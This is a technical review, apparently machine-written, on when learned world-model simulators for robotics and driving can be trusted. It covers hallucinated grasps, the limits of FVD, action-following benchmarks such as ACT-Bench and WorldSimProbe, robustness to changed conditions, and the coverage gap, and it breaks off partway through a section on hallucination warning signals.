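# When a learned simulator can be trusted: robustness, reliability and verifiability of world models

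## What a learned simulator is and what trusting one means

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a trained model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Engineers use these models when trials in the real environment are slow, expensive or dangerous, especially in robotics and driving. The most common kind generates video. It takes a camera image and a list of motor commands, and predicts the frames the camera would record if a robot carried out those commands.

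A learned simulator can produce frames that look realistic but show the wrong outcome. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot simulators, opens with an example. In a real trial, a robot's gripper closed beside a piece of fruit and came away empty. Given the same starting image and commands, a learned simulator produced a video of the gripper lifting the fruit. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, a plausible-looking prediction that departs from what the environment would do.

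### What the model estimates, and in what form

A learned simulator estimates p(o′ | h, a), the probability of each possible next observation o′ given the history h of earlier observations and actions and the agent's current action a. It uses the history because a single image seldom shows the whole situation (one finger of the gripper may hide the fruit). To predict further ahead, the model draws one next observation, adds it to the history and predicts again using the next action, so from the second step on its input includes its own predictions. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and its length in steps or seconds is its horizon.

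A model is a simulator only if its predictions depend on the action a. Under the definition in *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a generator that continues a clip plausibly whatever the robot does is not a world model, and neither is a policy, the rule or model that chooses an agent's actions. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also excludes inverse models, which compute the action needed to reach a desired state, and reward models, which score a situation without predicting how it will change.

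Learned simulators differ mostly in what they predict. Latent-dynamics models compress each observation into a short vector and predict the next vector. This takes little enough computation to train a policy on large numbers of rollouts, but nobody can tell just by reading the vector whether the gripper holds the fruit. Video generators predict the images themselves, which anyone can inspect, but they may spend much of their capacity on texture and lighting. Joint-embedding models predict an abstract representation of the future observation without reconstructing the image. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 implemented systems, of which 100 generate by diffusion or autoregression, 29 use latent dynamics and five predict embeddings. Where the environment consists of text, a language model can serve as the simulator. Given the transcript of a text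 adventure or web session so far and the latest command, it generates the environment's reply.

### Three uses and the price of a wrong prediction

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between planning with a simulator, training a policy inside it, and testing a policy in it. The phantom grasp causes a different problem in each of these uses. One model can serve more than one of them. For example, *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a simulator used both to test fruit-packing policies and to plan for them.

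In planning, a search procedure runs candidate action sequences through the simulator, scores the predicted futures and executes the best sequence. Because the search looks for high scores, it tends to find actions that the simulator overrates. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a released robot model separates good actions from bad ones. Of 484 simulated attempts that had failed, the model gave 79% a value above the halfway mark. Across four sets of tasks, the probability that a success received a higher value than a failure averaged 0.49, about the same as chance. On one of the four sets, the model rated only 2.5% of failures above halfway, but it also rated nearly every success below halfway. The robot completed over 98% of its ordinary tasks, so task success alone would not have revealed the fault. A planner that relied on those values would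 choose almost at random and could take wrong actions in the real world, though a robot that looks again after each move has some chance to recover.

A policy trained in the simulator can learn the simulator's errors and keep them after training. It practises on generated rollouts, so if the simulator rewards a grasp that closes beside the fruit, the policy can learn to close the gripper there. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence (2026)* observes that accuracy on logged data is no longer enough in this setting, because the simulator has to be right in the states the policy visits, and those change as the policy learns. The manipulation survey by Wang and colleagues therefore warns that a simulator may be good enough to rank policies and still be unsafe for optimizing them.

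Testing usually runs in closed loop, where the policy chooses each action after seeing the latest prediction, rather than in open loop, which replays a fixed list of actions. The harm comes after the test, when someone deploys a bad policy because it scored well. *ProWorld (2026)* points out that hallucinated successes inflate success rates and hide real failures. *DreamTrue (2026)* compares a baseline model's success rates with those from a reference simulator, a hand-built one whose output stands in for reality, over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The inflation is largest for weak policies, where it matters most. On the line fitted to the baseline's results, a policy that never succeeds would score about 9%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 91%. The baseline's average error was 12.9 percentage points, and further training on altered actions cut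 it to 7.1.

A learned simulator can mislead even when it correctly predicts that a policy will fail. In one case from *WorldFailBench (2026)*, the policy reached for a cloth and dropped it, but in the generated rollout it reached for the basket. Both count as failures, but an engineer who saw only the rollout would try to fix the policy's choice of target rather than its grip. The three uses call for different amounts of evidence because mistakes like these do more harm in some uses than in others.

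### Why trust is a problem here

A hand-built simulator is also imperfect, but people know where to look for errors because they wrote the sensor model and the scenario logic as separate parts and can compare each with physics or recorded data. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, describe replacing such a simulator with a generative model as an inversion of trust, because the simulator, which used to be the trusted component for testing the policy, is now itself an unverified product of training.

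A learned simulator also often gives users no way to query its state. Wang and colleagues audited the 163 systems and found only six that let a user query the state of an object or a physical parameter while the simulation runs. With a plain video model, a person or a second model has to judge from the pixels whether the fruit is in the gripper.

A deeper problem is that a learned simulator estimates p(o′ | h, a) from recordings in which a human driver or robot operator chose the actions. The recordings support this estimate only where they have coverage, meaning that they sample that region of situations and actions densely enough. But a policy under test chooses its own actions, including some that the operator almost never took.

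Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *MiraBench* that robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, with failures rare or filtered out, so failed grasps are thinly covered. They hypothesize that a model trained on such data multiplies two factors: a strong expectation about the future based only on the starting image, and a weak correction for the action. Given an image of a gripper poised over a fruit, the model then predicts that the fruit will be lifted, almost regardless of the commands. Yang and colleagues call this error optimism bias. Their account of the network's internal workings is a conjecture, but Xu and colleagues offer a reason to expect something similar that doesn't depend on those workings. If the data show only one action for each situation, a model can fit them perfectly without learning what any other action would have done.

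Oefinger and colleagues go further and call the gap between a generative simulator and reality immeasurable, since the model produces futures that nobody has recorded. That seems too strong, because anyone with the robot can run the same commands from the same starting observation and compare the two results, which is how the missed grasp came to light. Such a run is called a paired execution, and its record is ground truth for the prediction. But nobody can run every action that some future policy might choose, so the measurements always cover fewer cases than the simulator's users would like.

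### Verification and validation

Simulation engineering has established terms for these checks. Verification establishes that a model does what its specification says, and validation establishes that it matches reality well enough for a stated use. *M&S for T&E Guidance 3.0*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, illustrates verification with a model that is supposed to add two numbers, where the check is whether it does add them. The US Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61 (DoD (2024)) ties validation to "the specific intended use" and has a third term, accreditation, for the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. A simulation accredited for one purpose has to be accredited again for another.

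There is little to verify in a learned simulator. Its specification may cover the command format, the frame rate and the number of camera views, but nobody wrote down a law of contact for the network to follow, so a simulator that produces phantom grasps could still meet the specification. Only validation catches phantom grasps, and validation always depends on the intended use. A model that garbles the skin of the fruit but gets every grasp right would be adequate for counting successes but a poor source of images for training a vision system.

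Writing a simulator as a program restores what verification needs, which is a stated law that people can check. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models (2026)* presents this as a trade in which the designer gains that law but gives up the breadth that comes from learning. The program would still fail validation if it implemented the wrong law exactly.

### Robustness, reliability and verifiability

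Three criteria recur in the evidence on learned simulators, and all three can be defined using the simulator's error e(c, n) under conditions c after n steps. We measure this error on whatever the intended use depends on (for the fruit, whether the gripper is holding it) and fix a tolerance for it.

A simulator is robust over a set of conditions if e(c, n) stays within tolerance for every c in the set, with n held fixed. The conditions include lighting, objects and the robot's body. They also include the source of the actions, since a hesitant policy moves an arm differently from a practised human. This definition follows the ISO wording in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), where a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Tolerance of noisy camera images is a narrower property. The safety survey by Wang and colleagues points out that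 robustness to inputs does not establish that the predicted futures are safe.

A simulator is reliable if, under fixed conditions, e(c, n) stays within tolerance at every step up to a stated horizon, across repeated runs. One run is not enough because most of these models draw samples, so the same commands from the same image can produce a lifted fruit in one run and a miss in the next. Errors also feed into later predictions, and among the seven models that Duan and colleagues tested, strong short-horizon results did not consistently carry over to long rollouts.

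Verifiability is whether anyone can check a claim that e(c, n) is within tolerance. This requires a claim precise enough to turn out false and a reference independent of the simulator to compare it with. The term covers checks against reality as well as checks against a specification, so it is broader than verification. Other sources use these terms differently. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably (2026)* uses "verifiable" for models that permit formal analysis, and ISO/IEC standard 25059 classifies robustness under reliability.

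These properties are worth separating because a simulator can have any one without the others. One simulator might predict the next half-second of a grasp equally well in a thousand kitchens, but go wrong within five seconds and express its predictions as vectors that nobody can decode. It would be robust but neither reliable nor verifiable. Another might follow two-minute packing runs in a single factory cell accurately every time, until someone swaps the lemons for pears. If the factory keeps no recordings and permits no test runs, that simulator is reliable but neither robust nor verifiable. A third might use the learned rule that any object within five centimetres of a closing gripper rises with it. The rule is verifiable because people can read it and test it on a real arm. But it is not robust, since it fails with a heavy fruit or an off-centre grip, and it is not reliable, since each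 wrongly predicted grasp in a long run makes the simulated table less like the real one.

Outside a thought experiment, nobody could know that the kitchen simulator was robust or the factory one reliable. Robustness and reliability are properties of the simulator, and it can have them even if nobody is able to find out. Verifiability also depends on who has the robot and the recordings. It matters because accuracy that nobody can check is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction.

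The fruit video can be checked against the real run, which shows an empty gripper. It is harder to tell whether the error reflects a lack of robustness or of reliability, and it may reflect neither. If a simulator gives the starting image more weight than the commands, it can get a grasp wrong even in a familiar scene and within the first second.

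## Realistic images and correct responses to actions

Developers of video generators usually report how realistic the output looks, but a simulator that does not respond to its commands can still score very well on realism. The standard measure of realism is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues proposed in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018).

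### What FVD compares

To compute FVD, an evaluator collects a set of real clips and a set of generated ones. A neural network called I3D, trained to recognise human actions in YouTube videos, turns each clip into a list of numbers. The evaluator then fits a Gaussian distribution to each set and measures how far apart the two Gaussians are:

FVD = |μ_R − μ_G|² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½)

μ is the mean of a set, Σ is its covariance, R stands for real, G stands for generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average generated clip differs from the average real one. The second grows when the generated clips vary too little, too much or in the wrong ways. A lower FVD is better. Unterthiner and colleagues found that FVD rose when they blurred frames or swapped their order, and that it agreed well with human judgments of quality.

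The FVD formula does not include the action, so reassigning every generated clip to a different command would not change the score. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that FVD is based only on distributions of videos, and that older frame-by-frame measures have the advantage of comparing each prediction with its own ground truth.

Suppose that 80% of the grasps in a set of recordings succeed, and that the starting images give no hint as to which. A model that ignores the commands and shows a success at random 80% of the time produces the same mix of clips as the recordings. If it also renders them perfectly, its FVD approaches zero as the number of clips grows. In 1,000 recorded grasps, 800 lifted the fruit and 200 missed. On average, the model turns 160 of the misses into lifts and 160 of the lifts into misses. Its total of 800 lifts matches the recordings, even though it shows 80% of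 the failed grasps as successes.

Counting successes would not reveal this model's flaw as long as the commands came from the same operators. Testing a new policy would reveal it, but only if someone also ran that policy on a real robot. The simulator would give the same 80% score to a policy that misses nine grasps in ten and to one that never misses. In the notation of the previous section, FVD can test whether the model gets p(o′) right, averaged over the recorded actions, but a simulator has to get p(o′ | h, a) right for each action separately.

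FVD also has faults as a measure of realism. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) examines why a clip that flickers can still score well. It splits the distance into contributions from different visual properties and finds that, with I3D features, the appearance of single frames counts for more than flicker. With features from a newer network, VideoMAE-v2, flicker counts for more. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) reports that FVD almost entirely fails to detect unrealistic repetition over time, and that values from different papers may not be comparable because details as small as image compression change them. Better features can fix some of these faults, but FVD would still not take the action into account.

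### Two driving models on 400 clips

Testing whether a simulator follows actions requires pairing each generated clip with the command that produced it. *ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) does this for driving. Its 2,286 test cases each pair a short front-camera clip from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with a path for the car to follow next, such as a left curve or a stop. The simulator is given the clip and the path and generates the video that follows. A separate network, ACT-Estimator, then estimates from the generated video which manoeuvre the car made and what path it took.

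ACT-Estimator's estimates are used to compute two scores. Instruction-execution consistency is the share of clips in which the estimated manoeuvre matches the commanded one. Average displacement error is the mean distance in metres between the commanded path and the estimated path. On 8,407 real clips held out from its training, ACT-Estimator identified the manoeuvre correctly 94% of the time, and its average path error was 0.81 m. Vista, which Arai and colleagues treated as the state of the art in 2024, scored only 30.72% on instruction-execution consistency, while their own model, Terra, scored 44.11%. Part of the gap may be because Terra accepts a command at every frame, whereas Vista accepts one only at the start of each round of generation.

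A driving simulator could have a perfect match rate and still be incorrect. In one generated clip, the command was for the camera car to slow down and stop behind another car, but the car in front stopped too. Arai and colleagues call this causal misalignment. The command affected a vehicle that it should not have affected. Neither score would detect this, because both measure only the path of the camera car.

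Oefinger and colleagues propose a ladder of evidence for simulators. As a worked example for its lower rungs, they used ACT-Bench to test whether the more realistic of two driving models also follows commands better. They compared Vista, which generates video a clip at a time, with Epona, a 2025 model that generates it frame by frame. They used 400 nuScenes clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, so a model that picked manoeuvres at random would match the command one time in eight.

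They checked the estimator before relying on it. On real nuScenes clips it recovered the car's path to within 0.77 m on average, and its choice of manoeuvre agreed with a set of explicit rules on 93.4% of the clips it labelled. Their pipeline also reproduced Vista's published score of 30.7% on the videos that Arai and colleagues had released. Nobody had run Epona on ACT-Bench before, so they wrote an adapter to convert the commands to its format. The adapter infers the car's heading from its path, and on real drives its estimates were within 0.4° of the recorded heading on average.

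| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD with VideoMAE-v2 features (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Instruction-execution consistency (chance is 0.125) | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average displacement error | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of clips ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Admissible horizon | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. Choosing a simulator by FVD would have meant picking Vista, which makes the wrong manoeuvre two times in three. Using the features that respond more to motion widened Vista's lead. A third distance, which compares the distribution of driven paths instead of pixels, slightly favoured Epona (2.59 against 2.72). Epona was nearly perfect on curves and constant speed, but both models handled starting and stopping badly.

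The admissible horizon is the longest period over which the average displacement from the commanded path stays within 1.8 m, half the width of a US traffic lane. Vista drifted at about 1.06 m per second and Epona at about half that rate. With a looser limit of 3 m, Vista stayed within the limit for 2.8 seconds and Epona for the whole rollout. These horizons measure agreement with the command, so they do not show that a real car given the same command would have moved as it does in the video.

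Two models are too few to show how often realism and action-following diverge. A pair of models would rank the same way on both half the time even if the two qualities were unrelated, and one pair could rank in opposite orders even if the qualities usually went together. Vista and Epona also differ in architecture, training data and size, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the reversal. It used Vista's released videos but newly generated ones for Epona. The gap in FVD is only about 5%, although the 2.2 m gap in displacement is well above the estimator's error. The experiment does show that a good realism score does not guarantee that a simulator follows commands.

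### From command to motion, and from motion to contact

A robot simulator must move the arm as commanded and make objects respond correctly to the arm, as well as move the camera along the right path. In *WorldSimProbe*, Co, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the arm's motion and the objects' responses in six open-source models. They trained each model on data from each of three reference simulators (RoboTwin, ManiSkill and LIBERO), then ran more than 18,000 cases in those simulators. Because a reference simulator can execute any feasible command, they had a correct result for comparison even for actions that no demonstrator would take.

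| Suite | What the test varies | What earns a high score | Range of scores (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local calibration | A small change to one part of the command | The video changes in proportion, as in the reference | 32.6–77.0 |
| Global coverage | Commands taken from a different task | The arm moves as in the reference | 41.5–82.5 |
| Action source | Commands from several people and from policies early and late in training | The arm moves as in the reference | 35.3–78.2 |
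| Interaction grounding | Scenes in which the arm never makes contact | The object stays still | 37.1–77.5 |
| Interaction dynamics | Eight kinds of contact, such as pushing, tapping and dropping | A model judge recognises the right kind | 15.8–30.2 |

To score arm motion, Co and colleagues computed optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between frames, in both the generated and the reference video. They compared the two only at pixels where the reference shows the arm moving. The score is 100 × max(0, 1 − E/R), where E and R are the sizes of the flow error and the reference motion (R has a minimum value so that tiny motions don't distort the score). A model scores 100 if the arm moves exactly as in the reference, and zero if the error is at least as large as the motion.

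All six models simulated the arm's movement less accurately as the borrowed commands departed further from the usual motions for the scene, as one would expect if the models were defaulting to those motions. They also scored 10.8 to 16.1 points higher on commands from policies late in training than on those from the same kind of policy early in training. The simulators are thus least faithful for weak policies, which may partly explain why such policies tend to get inflated success rates.

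Learned simulators can also fail to reproduce the effects of small errors in a command. In a cube-stacking task, Co and colleagues increased a disturbance to the commands until the stack failed and kept failing. The reference simulator reached this threshold at a disturbance of 0.05. LingBot-VA, the model with the highest overall scores on RoboTwin and ManiSkill, reached it at 0.374, and Cosmos-3-Nano at 1.78, more than 35 times the reference value. Between the reference threshold and its own, each model still showed successes for commands that would have failed, so a policy with a slight but fatal error in its aim would pass.

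The grounding suite is the closest test to the phantom grasp. Co and colleagues built scenes in which the arm moves but never makes valid contact, and tracked whether the object moved anyway. The models passed 75.0% of the time on average when the scene contained extra objects that should stay put, and 54.5% when the arm passed close to an object. When the picture looked like contact but the commands needed to make contact were missing, the pass rate fell to 38.6%, and to 23.0% for Cosmos-3-Nano. The reverse error, in which an object doesn't respond to real contact, was rare in the samples they inspected. This fits the optimism bias that Yang and colleagues describe.

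Realistic video can also mislead automatic evaluators. For 500 rollouts driven by early policies or borrowed commands, human raters judged that the video followed the commands in 42.2% of cases, while a vision-language model classified 91.7% as following them. Inverse models infer the commands from the video, but even on correct reference videos their error was 3.1 times as high for early policies and 5.6 times as high for borrowed commands as for expert ones. ACT-Estimator does a similar job for cars, but its accuracy was measured on ordinary real driving, so it may be less reliable on odd generated manoeuvres. The optical-flow score was more reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.75 with human ratings on the unfamiliar commands.

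Co and colleagues also checked whether these errors affect a policy trained on the output. They had three of the models generate training videos for one task from identical commands. The choice of simulator made little difference on standard trajectories, where the resulting policies succeeded 78% to 86% of the time. It made more difference on unfamiliar trajectories, where they succeeded 53%, 34% and 21% of the time, with higher success for simulators with higher measured fidelity. The comparison covers only one task and three models, and all of WorldSimProbe takes place in simulation, so the figures for real robots could differ.

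Training appears to reduce some of these faults. Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, trained a video model on 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations and fed it the commands frame by frame. By their own measurements, it outperforms five open-source models on four of the five test suites, scoring 85.7 on interaction grounding and leading the next best model by 48.4% on interaction dynamics. It still trails on local calibration. A simulator can therefore get much better at broad motions and contact while still blurring small differences between commands.

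### Instructions that the scene cannot support

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTrustBench*, tested how video models respond to faulty instructions, such as ones that conflict with the starting image. The models receive an image and a written instruction but no motor commands, so the benchmark cannot show whether an arm moves as commanded. Its 1,207 pairs of instruction and image come from real robot recordings and consist of 533 ordinary tasks, 345 feasible tasks with a complication such as a half-hidden target, 228 counterfactual instructions that contradict the image or are physically impossible, and 101 unsafe instructions.

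The test covered seven models, including the commercial generators Kling-v2.6 and Veo-3.1-Fast. For the main results, three people rated each of 1,260 videos from 1 to 5 on up to 13 criteria, and Li and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. A model judge, GPT-5.4, scored the full benchmark on the same criteria.

Image quality hardly depended on whether the task was possible. Kling, the strongest model overall, scored 0.825 for image quality on ordinary instructions and 0.817 on counterfactual ones. Its score for completing the task fell only from 0.842 to 0.725, although most of the counterfactual tasks were impossible in the scene shown. In one example, the instruction mentioned a white cup that was not in the picture, and both Kling and the open-source Cosmos-14B added one. Contact was a weak point even in ordinary tasks, where Kling scored 0.525 for how the arm handled the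 object.

Human raters also scored realism, meaning how closely the video resembled real footage. Their scores fell for all seven models on counterfactual instructions (for Kling, from 0.608 to 0.374). So a careful person who has seen the instruction and the starting image can often spot the problem, even when the frames are sharp. GPT-5.4 scored realism much higher, giving Kling 0.782 on counterfactual instructions across the full benchmark.

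For unsafe instructions, the raters gave high marks to models that avoided or weakened the dangerous act. Kling did badly. The raters gave the lowest rating to 90% of its videos for instructions to damage the surroundings, compared with 50% of Veo's, though each figure is based on only ten videos. Kling's general skill at following instructions probably lowered its ratings here, since Li and colleagues show it generating a coherent video of a robot swinging a racket at a person.

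Whether this counts as a failure depends on the use. If a robot will imitate the video, the model should not produce an attack. But if an engineer is testing a policy and the policy swings a racket at someone, a simulator that shows a weaker blow than the real one hides what the engineer needs to find out. Arai and colleagues count Terra's ability to generate crashes on command as an advantage, because real footage of crashes is hard to collect. A simulator for testing should show the harm that an action would do, so the low safety ratings in RoboTrustBench are not evidence against a model used for testing.

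### Where realism still matters

Realism scores have some value because a policy that sees camera images needs images like the ones in its training data. If the generated gripper is blurred, the policy may choose an action that it would never choose in front of the real scene. A good policy could then fail even if the simulator responded correctly to every command. Oefinger and colleagues partly accept this argument. They treat realism as a minimum that a simulator must reach before it can be used for testing, but give no extra credit for exceeding it.

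The reply applies when policies that take images as input are tested in closed loop or trained on generated video. It is much weaker in open loop, where a blurred frame can only confuse whoever judges the outcome, and it does not apply to a policy that takes the vectors of a latent-dynamics model as input.

For planning, how realistic the images must be depends on what scores the predicted futures. If a vision-language model scores them, the frames must be clear enough for that model to interpret. *World Reasoning Arena* (PAN Team, 2026) tested this kind of planning on 15 household scenarios and 47 tabletop tasks. A vision-language model proposed actions and chose the one whose simulated result came closest to the goal. Planning improved significantly only with world models whose rollouts were useful for choosing actions, and good-looking output was not enough. The team's own model is among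 those it praises, so independent replication would strengthen the result.

Even where the reply applies, FVD is a poor measure of the realism that matters. Its features come from a network trained on videos of people, which may discard details that a robot policy reacts to. A more direct check would give the policy a real frame and a generated frame of the same moment and compare the actions it chooses. Even if the images match, the simulator can still respond wrongly to an action. After a phantom grasp, a sharp image of fruit in the gripper leads the policy to continue towards the basket, and a person reviewing the video has no reason to stop it.

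## Robustness to changed conditions

A simulator that follows commands correctly in one kitchen may go wrong in another with a darker worktop and a different policy controlling the arm. Robustness, as defined earlier, requires the error e(c, n) to stay within a tolerance ε for every condition c in a stated set C. This bounds the worst case, so a simulator that stays within ε in 99 kitchens and exceeds it in one is not robust over the hundred. A robustness claim also means little without a stated C, since "robust to lighting" could cover anything from slight dimming to complete darkness.

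### Four kinds of change

The predicted motion should stay the same when only appearance changes, such as when a blue gripper replaces a grey one. It should change with physical parameters, because a heavier or more slippery fruit may fall. A new policy changes the actions, and the simulator should predict their real effects. If an attacker alters the camera image by amounts too small to notice, the prediction should be the same as for the clean image.

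A simulator therefore has to ignore some changes and respond to others. A model that predicts a lifted fruit for every image and every command is unaffected by paint, lighting or attack, but it is useless. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, therefore define robustness and accuracy separately. They call a model robust if it predicts the same next state for every altered image that still depicts the same state. They call it robustly accurate if that prediction is also right, and they prove that this holds exactly when the model is robust and also correct on unaltered images. The bound above needs no separate accuracy condition because e(c, n) already measures error against ground truth, so the constant model violates the bound as soon as a grasp misses.

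Appearance and physics are sometimes hard to separate. A glint on the fruit may come from a lamp, or it may mean that the skin is wet and will slip, and a simulator that learned to ignore glints would lose that information. Weight causes the opposite problem, since a heavier fruit can look exactly like a lighter one. No simulator can tell a real melon from a good plastic one in a single photograph, so at best it can spread its predictions over the weights in its training data. A history that shows the arm nudging the melon might reveal its weight, but more photographs would not.

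### A new colour and a new background

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, measured how well planners perform when the scene changes. Their main test was Push-T, a two-dimensional task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. They tested three models, LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM. All three predict vectors rather than images and learned from the same expert demonstrations. The planner searched for actions in 30 rounds, each time scoring 300 candidate sequences by how closely their predicted outcomes matched an image of the goal.

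| Condition | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and goal taken from expert demonstrations | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Start and goal taken from a random policy's trajectories | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| The same, with the agent's colour changed | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| The same, with the background colour changed | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| The same, with the agent's shape changed | 26% | 52% | 18% |
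| The same, with the block's shape changed | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWM's success rate fell from 94% to about half when Maes and colleagues took starts and goals from a random policy's trajectories, which are unlike the expert demonstrations. On these starts and goals, it fell further to 12% when the agent changed colour and to 6% when the background did, although neither change affects how the block moves. The 12% and 6% therefore reflect the unfamiliar starts and goals as well as the new colour, and a new colour might lower the success rate less on familiar starts and goals.

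The success rates under changed conditions are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 trials each. With so few trials, a rate of 12% could easily be off by five points in either direction. The falls for LeWM and PLDM are much larger than this error, but DINO-WM's are not. An earlier version of the paper, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), reports 12% success for DINO-WM on the random policy's trajectories with no visual change, lower than the 18% that both versions report for a recoloured agent. DINO-WM already failed so often without visual changes that this test is almost useless for measuring its sensitivity to colour.

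PLDM kept its success rate when the agent changed shape but lost most of it when the agent changed colour, even though colour, unlike shape, can't affect how the agent pushes the block. LeWM's results across a wheel of background colours may help explain this. Its success rate stayed high for backgrounds near white, the usual colour, and for shades of green, the target's colour, but collapsed towards red, blue and purple. Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on particular contrasts between foreground and background instead of the geometry of the task.

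These results don't prove that the models predicted the wrong motion, because a new colour also changes the vector that the encoder produces, which could disrupt the comparison with the goal even if the predicted motion were right. Maes and colleagues recorded prediction error for LeWM and PLDM over 256 trajectories at each of four levels of shift. The error rose as conditions became less familiar, but the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped at every level. Setting the tolerance ε on raw prediction error may therefore be of little use for judging whether planning will work, which is a good reason to measure error in what the task depends on.

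Results were better on a simulated robot task with a cube, where *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tested LeWM, DINO-WM and a model that represents each object separately. DINO-WM and the object-based model stayed close to their normal success rates under every shift. LeWM did fairly well with new object colours and sizes, but a new background colour or camera angle lowered its success rate to about 48%, the same as a random policy's. Whether a colour change breaks a planner therefore depends on the model and the task, so a result from Push-T may not hold in other settings.

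Physical parameters have had less attention. The platform that Maes and colleagues built can vary mass, friction and gravity, but their published success rates for single changes cover colour, size, shape, angle, position and speed. Success fell when the block changed size or shape. But an enlarged block both moves differently and looks unfamiliar, so these tests can't show which difference caused the failures. Changing friction without changing the image would be more informative.

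### The coverage gap

A new policy changes the simulator's conditions even if the room and the fruit stay the same. Suppose a skilled operator records 1,000 grasps, of which 990 are well centred and 10 are off-centre. Training reduces the model's average error over the recordings, so the off-centre grasps carry only 1% of the weight. Suppose the trained model predicts the wrong outcome for 2% of centred grasps and half of off-centre ones. On fresh recordings from the same operator, it is wrong about 2.5% of the time. If an engineer then uses the model to test a policy that closes the gripper off-centre in 60% of its attempts, the error rate rises to about 31%.

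Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, gives a formula for this quantity and calls it representational risk:

R(θ, D) = E₍s,a₎~D [ D_TV( P\*(·|s,a), P_θ(·|s,a) ) ]

Here s is the state of the environment, a is the action, P\* is the true distribution of next states and P_θ is the model's. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. D is the mix of states and actions over which the average is taken. The coverage gap is the difference between R under the data collector's mix and R under the new policy's mix. Developers usually measure the collector's R because they have held-out recordings for it, but the simulator's users depend on the new policy's R. The two values also tend to diverge during a rollout, since an off-centre grasp leaves the fruit somewhere the operator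 never left it, and the next action starts from there.

A closely related problem in statistics is off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy collected. A standard method reweights the recorded outcomes. If the operator chose action a in situation h with probability μ(a | h) and the new policy would choose it with probability π(a | h), each outcome gets the weight π(a | h) / μ(a | h). In the grasping example, a centred grasp gets a weight of about 0.4 and an off-centre grasp gets 60. The ten off-centre recordings then account for 60% of the estimate, so one or two lucky grasps among them could change the result substantially. If the operator had never closed the gripper off-centre, the weight would require dividing by zero, and the recordings alone could not support an estimate.

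A learned simulator estimates the same thing by generating the missing outcomes. This can work better than reweighting, because the model may apply what it learned about centred grasps to off-centre ones. But with reweighting, a large weight such as 60 warns that data are scarce, whereas a simulator generates an equally sharp video whether it learned from 990 examples of a type of grasp or none.

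One of the baselines in Maes and colleagues' tests seems to have failed for this reason. TD-MPC2 is an agent with a learned simulator that normally trains online, so the results of its own actions keep entering its training data. When it learned only from the expert demonstrations, it succeeded on 12% of Push-T trials, against LeWM's 94% on the same data. Maes and colleagues conjecture that it chose actions unlike the expert's, which led to false predictions. A plot of its internal states does show its trajectories drifting away from the region the demonstrations cover. A software fault is unlikely because their implementation performed well with online training, though they ran that check on other tasks.

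### Warning signals from inside the model

It would help if a simulator signaled when a rollout enters a region with little training data. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) proposes three such signals. It also makes the stronger claim that "hallucination in world models is inherently a data coverage issue".

To test this, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 trajectories from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and Atari games. It contains 427 hours of video with recorded actions and rewards. The actions come from expert policies, distorted versions of those policies, random choices, people at a keyboard and several other sources, so the data include many mistakes as well as successes. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten. The model's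 design follows Dreamer 4, a recent video world model. An encoder compresses each frame into a list of numbers, a dynamics model predicts the next list from the action, and a decoder turns the predicted list back into a picture.

Each part can hallucinate in its own way. In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before any prediction. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, they may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. In action-marginalized hallucination, the dynamics model predicts much the same future whatever the action, which causes many phantom grasps. In scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout reaches an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

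The warning signals need no labels and no extra training. The tokenizer residual takes a predicted code ẑ, decodes it into a picture and encodes the picture again:

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

If ẑ describes a scene that the encoder and decoder cannot represent properly, the code that comes back is different. Flow instability uses the fact that the dynamics model starts each prediction from noise and refines it in several steps. At step k it has an estimate x̂ₖ of the finished result, and the signal measures how far this estimate still moves during the second half of the steps:

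u_f = average of ‖x̂ₖ₊₁ − x̂ₖ‖ over the later steps

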